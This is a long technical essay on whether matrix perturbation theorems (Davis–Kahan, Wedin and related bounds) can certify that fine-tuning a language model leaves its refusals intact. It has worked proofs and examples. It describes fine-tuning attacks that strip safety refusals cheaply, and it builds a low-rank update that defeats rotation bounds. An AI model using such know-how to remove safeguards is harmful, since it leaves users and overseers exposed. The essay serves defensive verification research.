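# Can matrix perturbation bounds certify that fine-tuning leaves safety behavior intact?

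## What would it mean to certify that fine-tuning left safety intact?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers first train it on a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Other people often adapt the finished model to their own purposes, such as tutoring in mathematics, by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the examples are harmless.

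The standard way to check whether a model's safety behavior survived fine-tuning is to send the model harmful requests and read its answers. It might also be possible to check the weights directly. Fine-tuning often changes the model's matrices only slightly, and classical theorems limit how far the main directions of a matrix can turn when the matrix changes slightly. If safety behavior depends on those directions, a short calculation on the weights might prove that it survived.

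### Weights and updates

Most of a model's parameters are in weight matrices. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that repeatedly multiply a vector x by a matrix W. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) count four such matrices in the part of a layer that moves information between tokens and two in the part that then processes each token separately. Fine-tuning replaces each W it changes with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update.

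Full fine-tuning lets every entry of ΔW vary. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W and restricts the update to a product ΔW = BA of two thin matrices. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training starts from the original model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although the full rank was 12,288. At rank four, with only two kinds of matrix adapted, the file for a fine-tuned copy shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

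The rank of BA limits how many independent directions it can act along, but not how large its effect is along each one, so BA can have low rank and still be large.

### Singular values, norms and angles

The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, and the corresponding directions are the singular vectors. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

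The singular values give two measures of a matrix's size. The operator norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, here 3. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values, here √10 or about 3.16. The two norms can differ greatly in large matrices. For example, if all 4,096 singular values of an update equal 0.01, its operator norm is 0.01 and its Frobenius norm is 0.64.

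Now suppose an update with rows (0.2, 0) and (0, −0.2), whose operator norm is 0.2, is added to W. The singular values barely change, to about 3.02 and 0.98. The leading direction turns by 5.7 degrees, from 45 to about 39.3, and the sine of that turn is just under 0.1. In a real model, one follows many leading singular vectors at once, and their span is a singular subspace. Several numbers, called principal angles, describe how a subspace turns. *Nonparametric principal subspace regression* (2019) gives the usual way to compute them. If the columns of the matrices U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. The symbol sin Θ denotes the collection of their sines, and the largest sine serves as the distance between the subspaces.

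### How researchers measure refusal

Refusal is a property of text, which none of these quantities involves. To measure refusal, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and have a judge, now usually another language model, label the answers. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that the judge labels successful. An attempt may wrap the request in a trick called a jailbreak, but studies of fine-tuning often send the plain request.

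Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) introduced a graded measure of harmfulness in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The average is the harmfulness score, and the share of answers rated 5 is the harmfulness rate. Both are useful because an average of 2 can mean that every answer is mildly harmful or that the model fully complies with a quarter of the requests.

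Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the distribution of requests, the model's settings and the criterion for success. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the measurements are valid. The current instruments are poor. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial tests and found them on average only slightly better than chance. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it answered harmful requests with single letters. The judge flagged many of those letters as unsafe. The same researchers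 found that a measure of refusal and a measure of harmful content disagreed on other fine-tuned models.

Chance in training adds to the spread in safety results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on the same harmless data several times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another 82%.

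### Certificates, tests and defenses

The idea of a certificate comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker can flip a classifier's answer by changing a picture imperceptibly. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of that field, defines a verification procedure as one that must not approve an input if some change within the stated radius would flip the answer. A deterministic procedure never approves such an input, while a probabilistic one does so with at most a small stated probability, such as 0.1%.

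Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by some amount ΔW. A certificate is a checkable condition on a model or an update that provably implies a stated fact about behavior. The simplest would guarantee that if ‖ΔW‖ is at most ρ, the fine-tuned model still refuses every request on a given list. The largest ρ for which the proof works is the certified radius. An update outside that radius may still be safe. Li and colleagues point out that, for classifiers, a failure to certify can mean either that the model is fragile or that the method is too loose. A bound so loose that it excludes nothing is vacuous, such as one showing only that the sine of an angle is at most 40.

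Testing on sample prompts gives a narrower guarantee. Suppose a model receives the same harmful request 1,000 times and refuses every time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard statistical interval, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to such tests. If n independent samples contain no failures, the failure probability is at most 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), with confidence 1 − α. For 1,000 samples and 99% confidence, the bound is 0.53%, which could still allow about 5,000 harmful answers per million. The bound also holds only for the setting tested. In the paper's example, the same model and prompt produced no harmful answers at a sampling temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, where tokens are chosen more randomly.

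The same interval can cover many prompts if the tester draws them at random from a stated distribution. *Lumos* (2025) describes such specifications, for example that a system responds safely with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. Such a bound, stated with its confidence level, is a certificate, but it covers only the copy the tester sampled. The next fine-tuned copy needs new samples. A perturbation certificate would extend a guarantee from the original model to every copy within the radius.

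A defense that has only worked in trials offers less assurance than one backed by a proof. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) recounts that many defenses for classifiers looked successful until researchers designed attacks specifically against them. A proof covers even untried attacks, as long as they stay within its assumptions.

The practical case for a certificate is that testing fine-tuned models takes a lot of computation and can still miss rare failures. LoRA makes these models easy to produce and store, but not to test properly. Fraser and colleagues needed 432 passes through a benchmark of 440 requests, about 190,000 answers, for what they call initial experiments on mostly small models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call complete re-validation after each update often impractical. By contrast, the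 operator norm of a LoRA update can be computed quickly from two thin matrices, without running any prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the evaluation can therefore occur regularly in use.

### What a certificate has to state

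"The model is still safe" is too vague to prove. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) shows how much one has to specify even for a single model and a single prompt. Its program explores the tree of possible responses and computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a response satisfies a given property. It needs the prompt, a deterministic rule that decides whether a finished response passes, a sampling temperature (the researchers use 1) and a threshold that separates safe prompts from risky ones. The researchers state that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so the bounds apply only to the probability of passing the chosen rule, even if that rule misjudges harm.

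What a certificate can guarantee depends on the decoding rule, which turns the model's probabilities into text. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so it may be possible to prove that fine-tuning leaves its answer unchanged. Under sampling, almost every response has some positive probability, including harmful ones, so a certificate can only bound that probability. Even small shifts can add up over a long answer. Suppose fine-tuning changes every token's score by at most ε, whatever the preceding text. At temperature 1, the probability of any single token then changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε), and that of a particular 200-token answer by a factor of at most e^(400ε), which is about 55 for ε = 0.01.

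In practice, refusals depend on the decoding rule. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. The verdict changed at least once for 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Even under greedy decoding, 5 to 12% changed across seeds, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and noise in the judge. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would have to account for rounding error.

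The class of updates matters at least as much. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten adversarial examples, for under $0.20. A condition on the size of the update applies regardless of motive, so it also covers an attacker's update if that update fits within the radius. But an attacker can train past the radius, so the certificate protects only where somebody checks the update and can reject it. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could do this, but nobody can when the weights are openly downloadable.

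A weaker claim could cover only typical updates, but "typical" would need a definition that real training satisfies. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small update in a random direction has very little overlap with any fixed low-dimensional set of safety-critical directions. It also argues that training does not move in random directions, so the result gives false reassurance about real fine-tuning.

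Finally, unless the guarantee holds with certainty, a certificate must specify how often it may fail and whether the randomness comes from the draw of test prompts or the sampling of tokens. Proving that behavior has not changed also doesn't prove that it is safe. If the original model complied with a harmful request, the fine-tuned model could comply too and still be certified.

### From a small update to an unchanged refusal

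A certificate built on matrix perturbation bounds needs a chain of five statements:

1. The weight update is small.
2. So a chosen singular subspace of the weight matrix barely rotates.
3. That subspace carries the safety behavior.
4. So the outputs of the whole network barely change on the prompts in question.
5. So the model still refuses.

Each needs its own proof or evidence. The size of an update can be measured, while the limit on rotation comes from a theorem that compares the update with the spectral gap, the distance between the singular values inside the chosen subspace and the rest (between 3 and 1 in the example above). A small update doesn't guarantee a small rotation if the gap is even smaller.

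Whether a subspace carries safety behavior is an empirical question about a trained model. The certificate requires that refusal survive as long as the directions in that subspace survive, whatever fine-tuning does elsewhere in the matrix. It is easy to test the converse instead, by deleting those directions and checking whether refusal disappears. If it does, refusal depends on those directions, but they may not be enough to preserve it.

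A bound on how much the model's outputs change has to cover the whole network, because each layer receives inputs that earlier layers have already altered. For a single matrix, bounding the change in output doesn't require analyzing subspaces, since the change is ‖ΔWx‖, which is at most ‖ΔW‖ times the length of x. Analyzing subspaces might make it possible to tolerate larger updates, provided they leave the important directions alone.

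The last step depends on the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the top token and the runner-up. Under greedy decoding, the choice of token cannot change if every score moves by less than half the margin. To guarantee an identical refusal, this must hold at every token, so the smallest margin in the refusal limits how far the scores can move. This condition is stricter than necessary, since a reworded refusal is still a refusal, but proving that every likely rewording is also a refusal is harder.

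If any of the five links in the chain rests on measurement alone, the conclusion that the model still refuses depends on assuming that what researchers measured on some prompts and some models also holds for this one. That conditional result may be useful, but it is weaker than a reader might expect from the theorem in the middle of the chain, and a tighter bound on the rotation would not strengthen it.

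## What do the subspace perturbation theorems say?

Arguments that a small weight update causes only a small rotation rely on two theorems from the early 1970s. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a perturbation can rotate the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, and Wedin's theorem does the same for the singular vectors of any matrix. An older inequality, due to Weyl, limits how far the singular values can move. Below, W is the original weight matrix, W′ = W + ΔW is the fine-tuned one, and a prime marks anything that belongs to W′, so σ₁′ is its largest singular value.

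### Singular values move little, singular vectors may not

O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, state Weyl's inequality for any two real matrices of the same shape:

|σᵢ′ − σᵢ| ≤ ‖ΔW‖ for every i.

No singular value can move by more than the operator norm of the update, however close together the singular values are. This is easy to prove for the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix W. An eigenvector of W is a direction e that W only rescales, so We = λe, where λ is the eigenvalue. The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of uᵀWu over all unit vectors u. Adding ΔW changes uᵀWu by at most ‖ΔW‖ for each u, so the maximum also changes by at most ‖ΔW‖.

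*Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (Wang, 2024) also gives Mirsky's generalization, which covers every norm that depends only on a matrix's singular values. In the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes in the singular values is at most ‖ΔW‖_F.

A small change to a matrix can still turn its singular vectors by a large angle. O'Rourke and colleagues start with the matrix that has 1 + ε and 1 − ε on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and change it into the matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). Both matrices have singular values 1 + ε and 1 − ε, but the leading singular vector turns by 45 degrees for every ε between 0 and 1/2, however small.

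### Principal angles

The first principal angle between two subspaces of dimension k is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to the k-th. For example, two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the angle between the planes.

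The largest of the k sines is at most 1 and also equals ‖P − P′‖, where P and P′ are the projections onto the two subspaces. A projection matrix keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. Some theorems instead bound the Frobenius norm of sin Θ, the square root of the sum of the squared sines, which can be as large as √k. For a subspace of dimension 100, a Frobenius bound of 10 or more therefore excludes nothing. A bound between 1 and 10 rules out all 100 directions having turned by 90 degrees, but one of them may still have.

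### The Davis–Kahan theorem and its proof

Chandler Davis and William Kahan published their sin Θ theorem in 1970. It assumes that W and ΔW are both symmetric. Choose some eigenvectors of W whose eigenvalues all lie in an interval [a, b], and choose equally many eigenvectors of W′. Suppose that every eigenvalue of W′ belonging to an eigenvector left out of the choice lies outside the wider interval (a − δ, b + δ), for some δ > 0. Then

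‖sin Θ‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / δ.

For the k largest eigenvalues, δ is λₖ − λ′ₖ₊₁, the smallest eigenvalue kept in W minus the largest one discarded in W′. The theorem applies only when δ is positive. The bound holds in the operator norm, the Frobenius norm and every other norm that depends only on singular values, provided both sides use the same norm.

The division by δ already appears with single vectors. Let e be a unit eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ, and f a unit eigenvector of W′ with eigenvalue μ. Since ΔW = W′ − W,

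fᵀΔWe = fᵀW′e − fᵀWe = μfᵀe − λfᵀe = (μ − λ)fᵀe.

So fᵀe = fᵀΔWe / (μ − λ). The left side measures the overlap between the old direction e and the new direction f. The numerator on the right is at most ‖ΔW‖, and the denominator is the distance between the two eigenvalues. If that distance is small, even a tiny update can cause a large overlap.

The proof for subspaces, as set out in *Notes on matrix perturbation and Davis-Kahan sin(Θ) theorem*, repeats this calculation with matrices. Let the columns of E be the chosen eigenvectors of W, with their eigenvalues in a diagonal matrix L. Let the columns of F be the eigenvectors of W′ left out of the choice, with their eigenvalues in a diagonal matrix M. The matrix X = FᵀE contains all the leaks at once, and its operator norm is the largest sine. The same subtraction gives

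FᵀΔWE = MX − XL.

Now let c be the midpoint of [a, b] and r half its length. Subtracting cI from both M and L changes nothing on the right, because the two extra terms cancel. After the shift, every entry on the diagonal of M has absolute value at least r + δ, so ‖(M − cI)X‖ ≥ (r + δ)‖X‖. Every entry on the diagonal of L has absolute value at most r, so ‖X(L − cI)‖ ≤ r‖X‖. The triangle inequality leaves

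‖ΔW‖ ≥ ‖FᵀΔWE‖ ≥ (r + δ)‖X‖ − r‖X‖ = δ‖X‖,

and dividing by δ gives the theorem.

The constant depends on the interval condition. If the chosen eigenvalues and the others interleave, so that no single interval separates them, the bound becomes (π/2)‖ΔW‖/δ, where δ is the smallest distance between the two groups. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, note that π/2 is the best possible constant in this case. They also calculate that for the bound to guarantee a sine of at most 0.01, the gap must be about 157 times the norm of the update. For leading eigenvectors, where the constant is 1, the gap must be 100 times the norm.

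### A two-by-two example

No cleverer proof could remove the gap from the denominator, as a small example shows. Let W be the 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 1 + g and 1, so that the gap is g, and let ΔW have zeros on its diagonal and ε in both off-diagonal entries. The operator norm of ΔW is ε for every g.

The leading eigenvector of W points along the first axis. If we rotate both axes by an angle θ, the off-diagonal entry of W′ becomes ε cos 2θ − (g/2) sin 2θ. The eigenvectors of W′ lie along the rotated axes when this entry is zero, which happens when tan 2θ = 2ε/g. The leading eigenvector therefore rotates by exactly half of arctan(2ε/g).

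With ε fixed at 0.005, only the gap varies in this table:

| Gap g | Rotation | Sine of the rotation | Davis–Kahan bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29° | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 2.9° | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 22.5° | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 42.1° | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The same update turns the leading direction by a third of a degree or by more than forty degrees, depending on the gap. The bound follows the true rotation closely and equals tan θ in every row. It slightly exceeds sin θ because it replaces fᵀΔWe with its upper limit, ‖ΔW‖. With the product's true value, ε cos θ, the formula gives sin θ exactly. So a theorem that uses only the norm of the update cannot guarantee a small rotation without also using the gap.

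The exact relation tan 2θ = 2ε/g is a case of equality in another result of Davis and Kahan, the tan 2Θ theorem. According to *Sharpening the norm bound in the subspace perturbation theory* (2011), this theorem covers off-diagonal updates, meaning those that only mix the chosen subspace with its complement.

### Wedin's theorem for weight matrices

A transformer's weight matrices are generally not symmetric, and many are not even square. A LoRA update BA need not be symmetric either. The relevant theorem is therefore the one in Wedin's *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition* (1972), which applies to arbitrary matrices. It bounds how far a perturbation can rotate a matrix's right singular vectors, which are directions in its input space, and its left singular vectors, which are the corresponding directions in its output space.

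Suppose that the discarded singular values of W, from σₖ₊₁ down, are all at most α, and that the k largest singular values of W′ are all at least α + δ, with δ > 0. Let U′ and V′ contain the k leading left and right singular vectors of W′. Then the left and the right subspaces each satisfy

‖sin Θ‖ ≤ max(‖ΔWV′‖, ‖ΔWᵀU′‖) / δ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / δ.

A companion version in the same paper uses the gap σₖ − σ′ₖ₊₁ instead, with the roles of the two matrices exchanged.

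The left and right rotations affect each other, so the proof bounds them together. Let t₁ and t₂ be their sizes, and let μ be the size of the relevant part of the update, which is at most ‖ΔW‖. Wedin shows that (α + δ)t₁ ≤ μ + αt₂, and that the same holds with t₁ and t₂ exchanged. The larger of the two, t, then satisfies (α + δ)t ≤ μ + αt, so t ≤ μ/δ.

In the operator norm, another shortcut is to apply the symmetric theorem to a larger matrix with W and Wᵀ in its off-diagonal blocks and zeros in its diagonal blocks. This matrix is symmetric, and its nonzero eigenvalues are plus and minus the nonzero singular values of W. Each corresponding eigenvector is a left singular vector of W stacked with its matching right singular vector, up to sign and scale.

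Wedin's bound for singular values carries an extra factor of √2 over the Davis–Kahan bound for eigenvalues, in the operator and Frobenius norms, when the group of singular values lies in the middle of the spectrum, with others above and below. The Davis–Kahan proof shifts all eigenvalues by a constant, but this step doesn't carry over to singular values, because adding a multiple of the identity to a matrix does not simply add that multiple to each of them. A certificate that follows the k leading directions avoids the extra factor.

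*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies the theorem to a language model's weight matrices before and after a single training step, with the step as the perturbation.

### Reading the gap from the original matrix

In the two classical theorems, δ depends on singular values of both the original matrix W and the changed matrix W′. This is awkward for statisticians, who treat W as an unknown truth and W′ as a noisy estimate of it. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2015) gives an example in which W is diagonal with entries 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and W′ is diagonal with entries 54, 37, 32, 23 and 21. For the second to fourth eigenvectors, the eigenvalues of W span the interval from 20 to 40, and the fifth eigenvalue of W′, 21, falls inside it. So δ = 0 and the classical theorem gives no bound, although the two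 matrices have the same eigenvectors.

Their variant uses only the gap in the original matrix. For d consecutive eigenvalues of a symmetric W, from λᵣ to λₛ,

‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2 min(√d‖ΔW‖, ‖ΔW‖_F) / min(λᵣ₋₁ − λᵣ, λₛ − λₛ₊₁),

where a missing neighbor at either end of the spectrum counts as infinitely far away. In the five-by-five example, the gap is 10 and ‖ΔW‖_F is about 12.6, so the bound is about 2.5. That is at least a number. But three sines cannot have a Frobenius norm above √3, or about 1.73, so the bound is still vacuous.

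The same paper compares the two theorems on simulated data. One experiment drew 1,000 samples of a 200-dimensional vector with ten directions of higher variance, estimated the covariance matrix from them, and repeated this 100 times. The median Frobenius norm of sin Θ was 1.80. The paper's own bound had a median of 7.30 and the classical bound a median of 376. The norm cannot exceed √10, or about 3.16, so neither median bound ruled anything out. In 25 of the 100 repetitions, the classical theorem gave no bound. With a different estimator and 2,000 or 4,000 dimensions, the new bound had medians between 1.90 and 2.69, low enough to rule out some possible values, while the classical medians ranged from 7.2 to 17.3.

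For the k leading singular vectors of a general matrix, Yu and colleagues prove

‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖ΔW‖) min(√k‖ΔW‖, ‖ΔW‖_F) / (σₖ² − σₖ₊₁²).

The squares come from applying the symmetric result to WᵀW, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W and which changes by at most (2σ₁ + ‖ΔW‖)‖ΔW‖. When σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are close, the bound is looser than 2√k‖ΔW‖/(σₖ − σₖ₊₁) by a factor of about σ₁/σₖ, which can be large, because σₖ² − σₖ₊₁² = (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)(σₖ + σₖ₊₁).

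For a certificate about leading subspaces, a simpler version in O'Rourke and colleagues is more convenient. With δₖ = σₖ − σₖ₊₁, measured on W alone, and an arbitrary update,

largest sine ≤ 2‖ΔW‖ / δₖ.

The proof combines Wedin's theorem with Weyl's inequality. If ‖ΔW‖ is at least half of δₖ, the right side is at least 1 and the bound holds trivially. Otherwise, Weyl's inequality keeps σ′ₖ₊₁ within ‖ΔW‖ of σₖ₊₁, so the mixed gap in Wedin's theorem is at least δₖ − ‖ΔW‖, which is more than half of δₖ.

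This gives a certified radius for the rotation step that anyone can compute before fine-tuning starts. To keep the largest sine below 0.1, the bound as stated allows ‖ΔW‖ up to δₖ/20. Keeping δₖ − ‖ΔW‖ in the denominator, without rounding it down to half the gap, allows δₖ/11. Whether real updates fit within such a radius depends on the gaps in trained models. After fine-tuning, a checker with both versions of a matrix can compute the principal angles directly from their singular value decompositions, without the theorem. The theorem is useful because it covers every update within the radius, including ones that nobody has made yet.

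Half the gap is a real threshold, because an update with a norm barely above it can rotate the leading direction by 90 degrees. In the two-by-two example, this happens when the update lowers the first diagonal entry and raises the second, each by slightly more than g/2, so that the second axis becomes the leading direction. Davis and Kahan's 1970 paper also contains a sin 2Θ theorem that uses only the original gap, but as Yu and colleagues point out, it does not bound sin Θ without further information, because sin 2θ is small both when θ is near zero and when it is near 90 degrees.

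### Separate bounds for inputs and outputs

Wedin's bound is the same for the left and the right subspace, though one may turn much further than the other. Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, separate the two by cutting the update into four blocks. Only two of these blocks can cause a rotation. One maps discarded input directions to leading output directions, and its operator norm is z₁₂. The other maps leading input directions to discarded output directions, and its norm is z₂₁. Let α be the smallest singular value of W′ restricted to the original leading directions, β the largest singular value of W′ restricted to the original discarded ones, and m the smaller of z₁₂² and z₂₁². If α² > β² + m, then

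right subspace: largest sine ≤ (αz₁₂ + βz₂₁) / (α² − β² − m),

left subspace: largest sine ≤ (αz₂₁ + βz₁₂) / (α² − β² − m).

If W is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and the perturbation adds 0.5 in the top right corner, then α = 10, β = 1, z₁₂ = 0.5 and z₂₁ = 0. The bounds on the sines are 0.051 for the right singular vector and 0.0051 for the left one, both within about one percent of the true values. Wedin's theorem gives about 0.056 for both.

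These bounds don't assume that the update is random, so they hold for a trained or a malicious update. Cai and Zhang also show that nobody can improve them by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. They construct a matrix and an update for which the true rotation is at least 1/√10 of the bound. This update has rank at most 2k for a k-dimensional subspace, so restricting updates to low rank, as LoRA does, doesn't exclude the worst case.

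The two-by-two example can be embedded in any large weight matrix W. Let uₖ and vₖ be the k-th left and right singular vectors of W, and add ε(uₖvₖ₊₁ᵀ + uₖ₊₁vₖᵀ). This update rotates the k-th left and right singular vectors toward uₖ₊₁ and vₖ₊₁, each by ½ arctan(2ε/δₖ). It has operator norm ε and rank two, so a rank-two LoRA can represent it exactly.

### Better bounds for random updates

Much stronger results hold if the update is random noise. O'Rourke and colleagues simulated a 400 × 400 matrix of rank two with a largest singular value of 200 and a gap of 8, and added noise whose entries were +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise has an operator norm of about 2√400 = 40, so the original-gap bound on the sine is 2 × 40/8 = 10, which is vacuous because a sine cannot exceed 1. In the simulation, the sine was usually below 0.2.

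The explanation lies in the product fᵀΔWe from the Davis–Kahan proof. A random matrix has a large operator norm because some pair of directions makes uᵀΔWv large, but for two directions fixed in advance the product is tiny compared with the norm. The classical bound has to allow for the possibility that the worst pair coincides with the singular vectors of W. O'Rourke and colleagues exclude this with a concentration assumption: for all fixed unit vectors u and v, the probability that |uᵀΔWv| exceeds t must fall off exponentially in some power of t. If W also has low rank r, and the entries of the update are independent with mean zero and bounded size, they prove that with high probability the sine for the leading vector is at most a constant times

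√r/δ₁ + ‖ΔW‖/σ₁ + ‖ΔW‖²/(σ₁δ₁).

The first term now divides √r by the gap, instead of the full norm of the update, and the other two terms have the large singular value σ₁ in their denominators.

Later work sharpens these results. Wang proves a version for Gaussian noise that covers whole subspaces and all norms that depend only on singular values, with better dependence on the rank. *Singular Subspace Perturbation Bounds via Rectangular Random Matrix Diffusions* (2024) also treats Gaussian noise, and *Geometric bias in eigenspace perturbation under random heterogeneous noise* (2026) treats noise whose variance differs across entries.

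Fine-tuning updates aren't random in this way. Each gradient step adds products of error signals with the inputs a layer receives, and both depend on the model's existing weights. We would therefore have to assume that ΔW is independent of the singular vectors of W, and Springer and colleagues argue that training does not move in random directions. An attacker can violate the assumption with the rank-two update above, for which uₖᵀΔWvₖ₊₁ equals the operator norm of ΔW.

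Two of the newer results replace the assumption of randomness with a quantity that a checker could measure. One is a theorem by Wang, whose bound depends on L, an upper limit on how strongly the update acts between the singular subspaces of a rank-r matrix W. Wang states the theorem for random noise, but the argument also covers a fixed update with a known L. The theorem offers no improvement for a square weight matrix of full rank, because the matrix's singular vectors span the whole space and L is at least ‖ΔW‖.

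The other is the main theorem of Tran and Vu, which holds for arbitrary updates. It applies when the gap is moderate, between 4‖ΔW‖ and σₖ/4. Let x be the largest |uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ| for i and j up to r, where r counts the singular values down to roughly half of σₖ. For rectangular matrices the largest sine is then at most

24√2 × [ (‖ΔW‖/σₖ) log(6σ₁/δₖ) + r²x/δₖ ].

This bound helps if σₖ is much larger than the gap and the update hardly interacts with the leading directions. For weight matrices, the factor r² is a serious obstacle. If 100 singular values lie above the halfway point, the second term alone exceeds 1 unless x is below about 1/340,000 of the gap.

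### Rotation is not function

All these theorems bound how far a subspace turns, but none of them bounds how much the matrix's output changes for a given input. The subspace can stay fixed while that output changes greatly.

Suppose a last layer turns a two-dimensional vector into scores for two tokens, the first of which opens a refusal. Let its weight matrix W be diagonal with entries 3 and 2, and let the input be (1, 1.2). The scores are 3 and 2.4, so under greedy decoding the model begins to refuse. Fine-tuning then shrinks the first entry from 3 to 2.2. The singular vectors and their order do not change, so every principal angle is zero. But the scores are now 2.2 and 2.4, so the model picks the other token.

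An update can also rescale the discarded directions without causing any rotation. For example, raising the second entry from 2 to 2.9 changes the scores to 3 and 3.48. With two or more leading directions, an update can also change which input direction maps to which output direction without moving the leading input or output subspace. For example, if a diagonal matrix has entries 3, 3 and 1, an update can rotate the first two output coordinates by ten degrees within their plane. Both leading subspaces stay the same, but every output in that plane turns by ten degrees.

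A small update can also cause a large rotation. In the last row of the table above, the leading direction turned by 42 degrees, but the update had an operator norm of 0.005, so no output moved by more than half a percent of the input's length. When two singular values are nearly equal, the matrix scales the two directions by almost the same amount, so it hardly matters which one counts as the leading direction. A certificate that rejects large rotations would reject this update unnecessarily.

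Some results bound a quantity closer to function, the change in the truncated matrix Wₖ, which keeps the k leading singular values and vectors and sets the rest to zero. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) lists the silence of the Davis–Kahan–Wedin theorem on this matrix among the obstacles to using it, and *Spectral Perturbation Bounds for Low-Rank Approximation with Applications to Privacy* (2025) bounds its change directly for symmetric matrices. Wedin's original paper already contains such a bound:

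‖Wₖ′ − Wₖ‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ (3 + σₖ₊₁/δ + σ′ₖ₊₁/δ).

A shrinking singular value changes Wₖ, so this inequality accounts for the first counterexample. The gap is still needed in the denominator, because when it is small, a small change in W can cause a much larger change in Wₖ. In the two-by-two example with g = 0.01, W changes by 0.005 in operator norm, while the truncated matrix W₁ changes by about 0.39. The discarded part changes by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two changes almost cancel in the output.

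## Which matrix, and which spectral gap, should the bound use?

The perturbation theorems hold for any matrix and any number k of leading directions, so a certificate has to specify both. Papers on safety subspaces (low-dimensional subspaces proposed to encode safety behavior) suggest several matrices. A certificate also has to fix the coordinates of the weights, because many sets of weights with different spectral gaps compute the same function.

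### Six candidate matrices

The simplest candidate is the weight matrix W, with δₖ = σₖ − σₖ₊₁. Fine-tuning changes it by exactly ΔW, so both sides of the bound are easy to compute. But the leading directions of W are selected by how much W stretches them, not by their relevance to safety. If they rotate, the layer amplifies a different mix of inputs or maps them to different outputs, which may or may not affect refusals.

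Another candidate is the change that safety training made, D = W_A − W₀, where W₀ is the base model's weight matrix and W_A is the aligned model's. *LoX* (2025) and *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) both use the k leading left singular vectors of D, which are the output directions in which training changed the layer most. With these vectors as the columns of Uₖ, the matrix Pₖ = UₖUₖᵀ projects onto their span. Ponkshe and colleagues also build a narrower version of D by fine-tuning the base model only on answers labeled safe.

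Fine-tuning turns D into D + ΔW, so the numerator of the bound is the same as for W. But the gap cannot exceed ‖D‖, so the bound 2‖ΔW‖/δₖ is below 1 only if fine-tuning changes the matrix less than half as much as alignment did. Rotation of this subspace is also a poor guide to behavior. The update ΔW = −0.99D undoes 99% of the alignment training in that matrix without rotating any of D's singular vectors. A large update in unrelated directions can displace all the leading vectors while leaving the whole alignment change in place. Ponkshe and colleagues keep the subspace fixed and measure the share of the update inside it, ‖PₖΔW‖_F²/‖ΔW‖_F², which requires no gap.

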